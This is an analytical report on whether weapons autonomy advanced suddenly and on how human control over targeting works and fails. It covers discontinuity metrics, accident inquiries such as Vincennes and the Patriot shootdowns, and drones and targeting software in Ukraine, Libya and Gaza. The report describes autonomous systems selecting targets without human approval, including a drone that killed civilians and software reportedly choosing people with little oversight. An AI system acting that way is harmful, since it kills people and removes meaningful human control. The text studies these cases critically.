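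In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) applied the same method to 24 loitering munitions made in ten states. They deliberately included failures, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow and two models that never found enough buyers, which reduces survivorship bias. They left out Iran's Shahed drones, partly because they knew too little about the drones' automation.

Manufacturers advertise most of the 24 as needing a person to approve each strike. The operator watches through a radio link and can call off the attack. On the usual definition, then, most of these weapons are less autonomous than the Harpy, which is decades older, and the share of loitering munitions that choose their own targets has fallen over time.

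Bode and Watts nevertheless see a trend towards more autonomy in targeting, and they have a point. Only three of the 24 were designed mainly to hunt radars, whereas about half were designed mainly to attack soldiers and unarmoured vehicles. Software that finds and tracks targets has spread to small, portable weapons aimed at people, though a person usually still approves the strike. The advertising also shows only how a manufacturer says it expects customers to use the weapon, not whether the software could attack without approval.

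### AI Impacts' measure of a jump

None of these researchers tried to calculate the size of a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) offers a way to do it. AI Impacts studied other technologies to learn how often they advance suddenly, as a starting point for judging whether AI will.

Their unit is years of progress. They take a record of some quantity, work out how fast it had been growing, and extend that trend to the date of the new invention. Then:

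**size of the jump in years = (actual value − expected value) ÷ earlier growth per year**

In the researchers' example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two a year, so it should now be 610. An invention takes it to 800 instead, 190 more than expected. At two a year, that extra growth would have taken 95 years, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. For quantities that grow by a percentage each year, they make the same comparison with an exponential curve.

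They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. They also called a jump robust if they judged by eye that it clearly broke from the earlier trend.

The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. Twelve of the 38, or 32 per cent, had a jump that was both large and robust. The researchers looked for abrupt cases and took suggestions from the public, so they describe these results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Large robust jumps accounted for only about 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend.

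How often they found a jump varied a great deal with what they measured.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of the largest ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
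| All others | Total books produced | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A feature is desirable but still far from the product's whole purpose, while a performance proxy is closer to what people wanted the product for. One likely reason for the difference is that an engineer can push a single feature very far by giving up others. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but it did not advance the usefulness of buildings by 10,000 years. The numbers are small, though, and some trends overlap, with four of them measuring the heights of tall structures in slightly different ways.

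Weapons show the same pattern. The first nuclear bombs made a jump in energy released per kilogram of explosive equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though its evidence was weak. Breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, produced no jump in rate of fire, because other guns already fired about as fast.

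Autonomy is probably a feature in this sense. A navy buys a close-in gun to stop missiles, and would accept one that needed a person's approval to fire if people could react quickly enough. So it would not be surprising if autonomy rose abruptly while the share of missiles intercepted rose slowly.

The size of a jump depends on the trend line as well as the quantity measured. The Great Eastern, an enormous civilian steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the Royal Navy's largest warships. When the researchers used a hyperbolic curve, on which growth keeps speeding up, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Land speed records have no jump of more than ten years if the researchers fit one line to all of them, but four if they divide the record into several periods. The choice of trend line depends on what the analyst thinks people at the time should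 have expected.

### Sempere's estimate from 50 technologies

AI Impacts picked cases that looked abrupt, so its figures cannot give the odds of a jump in an ordinary technology. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate those odds from Wikipedia's history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere took 50 technologies from it, read about each and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50, or 24 per cent, had a big jump. Sempere guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, or 8 per cent. Among technologies that had a big jump, the time before the first one suggested a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year.

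These are one person's judgements after quick reading, and Sempere admitted that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many. Eight of the 50 overlapped with AI Impacts' cases, which allows a partial check. Sempere had listed seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three.

A member of the AI Impacts team pointed out another problem, which is that some entries on the list are as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, and a jump in any one of them may be enough to mark the whole field as a "yes". The chance of a jump in any single technology would then be lower than the list suggests. When Sempere compared broad and narrow entries, big jumps were equally common in both, at 24 per cent, although medium ones were more common in the broad group. Both groups are too small for this comparison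 to settle much.

Another critic thought the exercise was close to useless because, with enough archives and hindsight, someone can nearly always find a number that rose smoothly before a famous event. The progress of large ships may have been continuous for European shipbuilders, but it was not for Tokugawa Japan when the ships arrived. This critic would ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them. Sempere replied that the survey's examples had not been chosen for their smooth trends, which is true, and that they included plenty of jumps. But the objection is serious for weapons. A pilot who meets a naval gun in automatic mode for the first time can reasonably see a sudden change, even if the navy spent twenty years improving the gun and reasonably sees a gradual one. The critic's question is about recognition and use, whereas AI Impacts mostly measured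 capability.

Neither study helps much with autonomous weapons in particular. A base rate of 8 or 24 per cent is a reason not to rule out or assume a jump before looking at the evidence, but it cannot show whether one happened.

### Three ways to measure one invented battery

Suppose a missile battery defends a country's coast. In 1950 a machine takes over one of six targeting tasks, and another task follows every ten years until 2000, when the battery begins to fire by itself. Three analysts later study its history. One counts the automated tasks. Another asks whether the battery is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The third calculates the average number of targets the battery engages per human decision.

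| Year | Task automated | Automated tasks | Autonomous weapon? | Targets per human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Detecting | 1 | No | 1.0 |
| 1960 | Tracking | 2 | No | 1.1 |
| 1970 | Identifying | 3 | No | 1.2 |
| 1980 | Prioritising | 4 | No | 1.3 |
| 1990 | Selecting | 5 | No | 1.4 |
| 2000 | Firing | 6 | Yes | 12 |

Until 1990 an officer approves almost every shot. The last column rises slightly above one because a single order sometimes covers two aircraft flying together. In 2000 the officer turns on automatic mode once, and the battery engages 12 targets before anyone has to make another decision.

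The count of tasks grows steadily by 0.1 a year. The trend predicts six tasks in 2000, and there are six, so the jump is zero years by AI Impacts' formula.

The yes-or-no label switches to "yes" in a single year after half a century of "no". The formula is undefined here because it divides by the earlier growth, which was zero. A label with only two values cannot change gradually, which is why this looks like the most sudden change of all.

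For targets per decision, growth before 2000 was 0.01 a year, so the trend predicts 1.5. The actual figure is 12. Dividing the difference of 10.5 by 0.01 gives a jump of 1,050 years. An exponential curve through the 1950 and 1990 figures would give about 245 years instead. If the officer had approved each target individually before 2000, the figure would have stayed at one, and the formula would fail again because it would divide by zero growth.

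All three analysts have described the same battery correctly. Someone who calls its history gradual is counting each task equally, giving firing no more weight than tracking. That is reasonable for an engineer, since each task may have taken similar work to automate, but it is a poor choice for anyone who cares about how much people decide, because automating the first five tasks hardly changed that and automating the sixth changed it enormously.

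Real weapons are messier than the invented battery, but the arrival of close-in guns in the late 1970s resembles its final step.

### Whether the data can support an estimate

Existing public data cannot support a discontinuity estimate for weapons autonomy as a whole. Such an estimate needs repeated, dated measurements of one quantity, starting long enough before the supposed jump to establish a trend. Roff's yes-or-no codes are the nearest thing to a count of tasks, but they cover only surviving weapons from five countries and are no longer available. SIPRI's list of weapons that can engage targets by themselves starts from zero in 1976, so there is no earlier rate by which to divide the size of a jump. Bode and Watts provide the best guide to how particular systems changed, but they deliberately did not quantify those changes.

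A researcher might be able to estimate something narrower by applying AI Impacts' method to the reaction times of close-in guns, or to the number of targets that air defence radars can track. The figures would come largely from manufacturers. They would measure how quickly capability grew, but not how much people still decided, which is the subject of most of the argument about autonomy.

The datasets are good evidence for a weaker conclusion, that autonomy did not arrive everywhere at once. Machines took over different targeting tasks at different times over several decades, and the ability to search for a target and attack it without human help stayed rare until at least 2017. The datasets don't show whether the few large steps, such as the end of shot-by-shot approval on warships, were jumps in the sense that matters for human control.

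Navies may hold the records needed to answer this. If their logs show when crews switched their guns to automatic, how long they left them on and how many targets the guns engaged, researchers could calculate targets per decision for every year since 1980. They would still need an earlier trend for comparison, and the figure was probably close to one before automatic guns.

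## Accident inquiries and experiments on human supervision

Counting targets per human decision would treat an officer who studies a radar track for five minutes the same as one who presses a button because the screen shows a missile. Human control could therefore shrink while the number of decisions stayed the same. Accident inquiries are among the few public records of what the people at the console knew, how long they had to decide and what they did.

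### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis combat system. The airliner was climbing out of Bandar Abbas on its way to Dubai, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack.

Aegis had tracked the flight correctly. Tapes analysed for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missile hit it. They also show it sending only a type of identification code that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can send it too. But the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending and sending a military code.

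The mistake about the code came partly from the equipment's design. An operator selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The identification equipment did not automatically follow a selected aircraft, so as the airliner flew towards the ship, the equipment kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large shared screens.

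The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. In the half minute before the captain decided to fire, the sailor who relayed information about the aircraft began reporting that it was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Investigators thought he might have confused range with altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distort information that contradicts their belief.

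Bode and Watts put more weight on a change that Aegis made by itself. It switched the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 passed to a U.S. Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft. The investigators ruled out a related mix-up, in which the data link between ships gives two aircraft the same number at once. But their timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been about 385. The similar speeds suggest that the crew may have read the wrong aircraft's data, although that aircraft was at 11,900 feet and the crew reported 7,800.

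Several people could have caught the error. The consoles displayed altitude as a number, but the captain's large screens could not do so. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had a console in front of him and did not check it. He told the inquiry, "Data to me doesn't mean anything", and explained that he had reacted to people he thought reliable. Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it.

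The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time directing a battle with Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books fell off the desks. About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, judged the same aircraft harmless. But the Sides was not in the gun battle, and its captain took into account how far from his own ship the aircraft would pass, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the captain who fired than it first appears.

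Flight 655 is a poor example of a machine displacing people, because the ship's crew identified the target and the captain decided to fire. The investigators concluded that he might have held fire if he had relied only on the computer's data. The case shows that a person can have full authority over a weapon and still not know the most important facts about its target.

The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision, while General George Crist of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. Aegis kept no retrievable record of what the captain did at his console, so the tapes could not resolve the disagreement.

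Most of the changes that followed were meant to give crews better information. The investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification query follow the selected aircraft. They recommended no change to the rules of engagement and no punishment. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Bode and Watts add that the navy spent seven years on research that led to further changes in the controls.

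### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. This time the machine misidentified the aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew.

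Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to a friend-or-foe query. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, although the threat from Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft and got no answer. Its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the airmen did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

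The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The British board of inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

People decided to fire, so they were formally in control. Their decision added little protection, however, because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the classification they were supposed to judge. Even the friend-or-foe query was only partly an independent check, because the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile when the crew took it as confirmation.

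On 2 April, Patriots shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed both shootdowns and found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board also thought Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

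The ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles affects how far a crew can trust an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that the system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it produces about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms are false. If the enemy fires 500 missiles, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is false. It would be reasonable for a crew to trust the screen in the second war but reckless in the first, even though the system is equally accurate in both.

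After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from the Air Force before each engagement. This was another case of permission changing abruptly, this time towards less autonomy, while the machine's capability stayed the same. Hawley said that the rule took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves too little time to ask. As a more lasting remedy, the Defense Science Board recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more control. The head of Britain's Strike Command called for a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

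### MH17 and PS752

Automation was probably not the main cause of two later disasters that often appear in the same discussions. On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. A Buk battery normally includes a separate radar vehicle and a command vehicle, but the crew that fired seems to have had only the launcher, with no link to civilian air traffic data. Experts whom Bode and Watts cite think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Ukraine had also left the airspace open after more than ten of its military aircraft had been shot down in the area within a month. It is not publicly known what mode the launcher was in.

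On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1 system at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran was expecting American retaliation for its attack on bases in Iraq. An Iranian commander said the operator took the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts point out that an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the automatic mode should not have confused them, which suggests the crew was using manual mode. The short time limited human control, but the decision looks like a mistake made by a frightened person.

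### From controlling to supervising

The commanding general of the Army's air and missile defence centre asked for a study of human performance in the Patriot shootdowns, separate from the official inquiry. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory says the general did so because 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war had hit friendly aircraft. That is two out of 11, so the percentage is an unreliable guide to how often such accidents would happen in another war.

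Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, had long worked on Patriot. He argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, and in earlier Army research that automation changed the operators' job without making it easier. Operators who had once directed engagements now mostly watched a computer do so, with few points at which they could influence it. But they still had to notice when it was wrong and step in within seconds, which takes constant attention and a good understanding of air combat. Hawley warned against treating the operator as a "warm body" at a control station.

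The Army made this harder by cutting the training and experience of Patriot crews between the two wars with Iraq. Over those 12 years it trained the officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking aircraft "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army also knew before the second war that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. It treated this as a software fault and kept promising that a fix was close.

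Some of the Army's confidence was based on doubtful figures. Officials said that Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional investigation later put the overall figure below 9 per cent.

Hawley's research is the best evidence here that human control shrank while formally staying in place, because it follows one weapon and its crews over many years. It also shows that automation was only part of the reason, since the Army chose to cut training. A more cautious army could have bought the same weapon and trained its crews harder.

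Bode and Watts used these four cases and their catalogue of 28 air defence systems to work out what real control requires. They name three conditions and add that operators must be able to call off an attack.

| Condition | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot crew, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how the system picks targets and where it fails | An operator left the identification query pointed at the airport | Training covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms |
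| Understand the situation | The consoles showed the right altitude, but the captain's large screens did not | The crew could not see the wider air picture |
| Be able to question the machine instead of over-trusting it | Correct data and several minutes, but during a gun battle | About one minute and a friend-or-foe query |
| Be able to call off the attack | Yes | Yes |

A simple in-the-loop test would detect only the last row, and both crews pass it. Bode and Watts want states to write the three conditions into international law as firm limits. That would be difficult for missile defence, because a strict reading of the third condition would seem to forbid automatic mode against ballistic missiles, when crews need it most. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success, with at least eight of the nine engagements achieving their aim.

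### Successful engagements and experiments

Public inquiries examine accidents, not the occasions when a missile battery correctly leaves an airliner alone. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 war, so even a very small chance of failure each time could produce a few shootdowns. Researchers can learn from accidents how supervision fails, but not how often it works or whether crews would have made fewer mistakes with less automation. To find out, they would need comparable records of uneventful engagements and of friendly fire from manually operated weapons.

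The inquiries are incomplete. The Defense Science Board published a short summary and kept the full report classified. The Vincennes investigators were American officers judging their own side, and they had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorder. Bode and Watts suspect officials find it easier to blame human error than to question a weapon's design. The British inquiry is an exception, because it named the Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement and its crews' training as contributory factors.

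Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers can count good decisions as well as bad ones. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Too much trust in the machine, usually called automation bias, varied with how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

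This suggests that brief training might make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors, which resembles what happened with Patriot. The evidence is indirect, though. Horowitz and Kahn could assign the advice at random but not people's prior knowledge of AI, so something else about the knowledgeable participants might explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, not a crew defending a ship while colleagues shouted altitudes. And the experiment measured responses over a short session, whereas Hawley worries about crews who watch a mostly reliable machine for years, as users of AI agents may when they approve one routine request after another.

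### Control before the launch

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who interviewed more than 50 military practitioners, thinks people in this discussion look for control in the wrong place. Her example, in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, is an ordinary bombing mission by a piloted F-16. Intelligence staff identify a military compound, and lawyers and commanders approve it. Others estimate the danger to civilians and choose the bombs. On a rainy, overcast night the pilot flies to the right area, waits for the computer to suggest when to release the bombs, then presses the switch. Satellite signals guide the bombs to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the target and makes no legal assessment of it.

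The operator on this flight was passive, although nobody calls the weapon autonomous. If a passive operator proves that people have lost control, they had already lost it here. Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that control is distributed among everyone who planned and approved the strike. Intelligence personnel, she writes, arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. She accepts that automation could reduce human control at any stage of the process, but denies that it must.

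Wood (2026), a philosopher, goes further and argues that people can control even a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, by limiting where it operates and what it may attack. Wood compares this to a smart thermostat that senses its owner's temperature and adjusts the room to suit. If the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. In Wood's view, the owner still controls the thermostat and is to blame for forgetting the visitor. Likewise, a weapon can extend the will of the person who deploys it, even if that person does not watch each attack.

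Wood's argument about responsibility is persuasive, but it depends on states and armed forces acting in good faith. It is a weaker answer to Bode and Watts, who care whether anyone can prevent a particular mistake. The thermostat's owner may be fully responsible and still be unable to help the colleague once the room is cold.

The Tornado shootdown supports Ekelhof's description of how control works and shows how it can fail. People had made decisions about the missile criteria, the aircraft's route and the identification codes well before the launch. The British board thought planners might have chosen a different route if they had considered where the Patriot batteries were. Nobody saw how these decisions would combine, and the only people who could still stop the launch knew too little to see why they should.

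People can control a weapon through early decisions much better when its surroundings are predictable, as they were for the CAPTOR mine on the deep ocean floor. Patriot's designers, by contrast, could not foresee a friendly jet with a broken transponder descending towards a battery that was cut off from its headquarters. A passive operator is therefore weak evidence of lost control when planners can predict what the weapon will encounter, but much stronger evidence when they cannot.

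## What current wars show: drones and targeting software since 2020

Weapons that searched for and chose their own targets, such as the Harpy, were still rare in 2017. The wars since 2020, in Libya, Gaza and above all Ukraine, offer some evidence of whether machines have begun to choose more of the targets. That evidence is hard to interpret because often only the side that launched a drone knows how its target was chosen, and that side may want to hide or advertise this.

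### Finishing an attack without the link

The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video over a radio link and steers it into the target by hand. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls this link a tether. If jamming, hills or distance cut it, most drones crash or drift off course.

Terminal guidance is the common remedy for a lost link. The pilot flies close enough to see a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the vehicle from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot fails. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an August 2026 summary of a New York Times investigation, reported that Russia and Ukraine had so far used machine vision on a large scale only in this last stage, after an operator had chosen the target.

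This is the same division of work as in the Wren torpedo of 1943, where the crew picked the ship and the torpedo did the final steering. Under the American definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous. Once the link drops, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target, but the same is true of many homing missiles.

Some drones may have gone further. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukraine used loitering munitions which struck without human approval in the final stage. These reports could describe a drone that loses its link and continues towards the tank its pilot marked, or one that loses its link and searches for a tank itself. An outsider who sees only the explosion cannot tell which. Around the end of 2024, Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?*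 described drones in Ukraine that could target people, but only when a human directed them to.

### Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Three reports go beyond terminal guidance and describe weapons that found their own targets. The earliest concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition that, according to a United Nations report, may have attacked militia fighters in Libya by itself in 2020. Undark calls this the first potential use of a fully autonomous modern weapon, but adds that it is difficult to prove that no human was in the loop. The wreckage looks much the same whether or not an operator was in control, so settling the question would require the weapon's settings at launch or a record of its radio traffic. The Libyan case is therefore evidence that the capability had probably reached a battlefield, but only weak evidence that anyone used it.

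The second report comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He told New Scientist that ten AI-controlled quadcopters, programmed by people before launch, had flown at Russian positions near Bakhmut two years earlier with no video and no connection to an operator. Operators later flew other drones over the area and, he said, found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026 by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, described his statements as the only evidence that soldiers had died in this way.

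This evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living, and the later inspection could show what was damaged on the ground but not what the software had recognised. Yet other writers have repeated the story with growing certainty. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) had written without qualification, in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, that the swarm had killed at least two combatants. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, outsiders learned of a first in the history of weapons about two years late, and only because somebody involved chose to talk.

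Physical evidence supports the third report. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a small model aeroplane, and it was flying in a group of about six. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of them was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The one in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the investigators could read its stored images of the terrain and the code that determined which kinds of target it would attack.

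From this they worked out how the attack probably went:

1. An operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station.
2. On the way, the drone compared the ground below with its stored images to stay on course.
3. Near the station, it searched the camera picture for objects like the propane tanks it had learned to recognise, and picked one.
4. It missed. According to Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, it hit a wall and exploded close to people who were sheltering there.

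The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone without a radio can still fly to fixed coordinates without choosing a target. The case that the drone selected its own target depends on the camera, the computer and above all the code. Readers have to trust Ukrainian officials about the code, and those officials have an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. New York Times reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

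Other evidence supports the officials' account. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack. Three days before the deaths, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia was starting to deploy an autonomous Molniya in large numbers in the region. The combined evidence is much better than that for Libya or Bakhmut, but obtaining it took a good deal of luck. Some of the drones failed to explode, and their makers had not encrypted the computer.

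It is arguable whether the Molniya drone that killed three Ukrainians was an autonomous weapon. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim, but they also selected one particular petrol station. Under the American directive, ordering an attack on a specific group of targets counts as selecting them. The Molniya was therefore semi-autonomous if the fuel tanks at one station are such a group, but autonomous if the operators knew only that there would probably be some tanks in the area. The three people died because the drone steered badly, which a human pilot might also have done.

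Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests were publicly known by late August. Cory Alpert went further in *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times about reported strikes by Ukrainian Hornet drones on supply routes to Crimea that June. Alpert wrote that the drones locked on to targets and struck "all without human intervention". Drones with terminal guidance also lock on to targets, so the description doesn't establish whether a person had picked the targets first.

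### Fielded, or still on trial

CSIS's July paper seems to contradict these reports. In it, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande judged that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the drone itself. They thought Russia had come closest, with the V2U attack drone. But they also called the V2U fully autonomous, and near the end of the paper they wrote that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement.

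The two statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" is a stricter standard than "fully autonomous". Bondar and Mande describe a machine that receives a goal and works out the rest, including its route, how to navigate without GPS, which target to hit and how to strike it. The Molniya at Zaporizhzhia did not do all of this, because a person had set its course and destination. A drone can therefore meet the American definition, which covers only selecting and engaging targets, and still fall well short of the CSIS standard. Most of the apparent disagreement is about how to define autonomy. The stronger statement also supports Bondar and Mande's argument that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy now, so it deserves some caution.

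Staples reports that after the Zaporizhzhia attack, Bondar called the Nvidia chip "the best proof" that Russia was actively testing autonomous targeting. Ukraine dates the tests in the region to May. Zakharchenko called much the same activity mass deployment. Whether launching a weapon at a city in waves counts as testing or use matters to the engineers but not to the people living there.

Listing who does each task makes it easier to compare the new drones with older weapons.

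| Task | Piloted attack drone | With terminal guidance | Autonomous Molniya | Harpy, about 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the place | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Choosing the kind of target | Person | Person | Person, before launch | Person, before launch |
| Choosing the individual target | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Steering the last stretch | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
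| Calling off the attack | Person, while the link holds | Person, while the link holds | Nobody | Nobody |

The last two columns are identical, so people gave up the same decisions to the Molniya as they had to the Harpy a generation earlier. The two weapons differ in what they have to recognise. The Harpy detects a radar's transmissions. A propane tank transmits nothing, so the Molniya has to pick it out of a camera image of a city, the kind of cluttered scene that limited earlier target-recognition software to use at sea or in the air. Since the drone missed, the attack is better evidence that Russia was willing to try this in a city than that the software could do it well.

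### Software that proposes targets

Ekelhof argues that intelligence staff do most of the work of targeting. Targeting software takes over part of that work. When a person chooses from a list of targets that this software has produced, the drone's own software matters less.

Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, separates three uses of targeting software. It can describe, by collecting and presenting data from many sensors; predict, by finding patterns in past data and estimating what is likely; and prescribe, by recommending what to do. Software that only describes leaves the selection to its user. Software that predicts who is a fighter has already done much of the selecting, and software that recommends a strike leaves the user little to do except approve or reject it.

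Ukraine's Delta began as a descriptive tool. According to CSIS, volunteers designed it in 2016 as a digital map to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. Developers then added one application after another as the war required them, including tools to keep drones out of each other's way, identify friendly forces, send secure messages and stream live video with AI analysis. Delta now takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, microphones that listen for aircraft, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. The U.S. Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that it joins every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network.

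Delta began as a map and took on more of the work in stages, with no clear date on which it became something more. SAGE, the American air defence network of the 1950s, also took on more of the work in stages. Russia is building a counterpart to Delta called Svod, and its drone units already use another system, Glaz/Groza, which civilians developed.

The Maven Smart System is American software for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a formal programme of record and, in effect, the core of the Pentagon's plan to connect all its forces. People were already using Maven before this decision gave it official standing. Bondar and Mande point out that Maven's makers built it to provide a shared picture of intelligence, not to plan missions or direct thousands of drones at once.

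Critics of targeting software most often cite Israel's Lavender and Gospel. Undark reports, citing an investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Lavender chose human targets in Gaza from patterns in their behaviour, with "little human oversight". If the report is right, Lavender belongs at the predictive end of Bode's scale, and it selected people, whereas nearly all older autonomous weapons selected machines.

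How well human approval works as a check depends on the length of the target list, its error rate and the time spent on each name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program searches the records of a million people and lists 1,000 of them as fighters, but 100 of those are civilians. An officer who spends half an hour on each name needs 500 hours. At 30 seconds each, the review takes a little over eight hours, but the officer might catch only ten of the mistakes and approve the other 990 targets, including 90 civilians.

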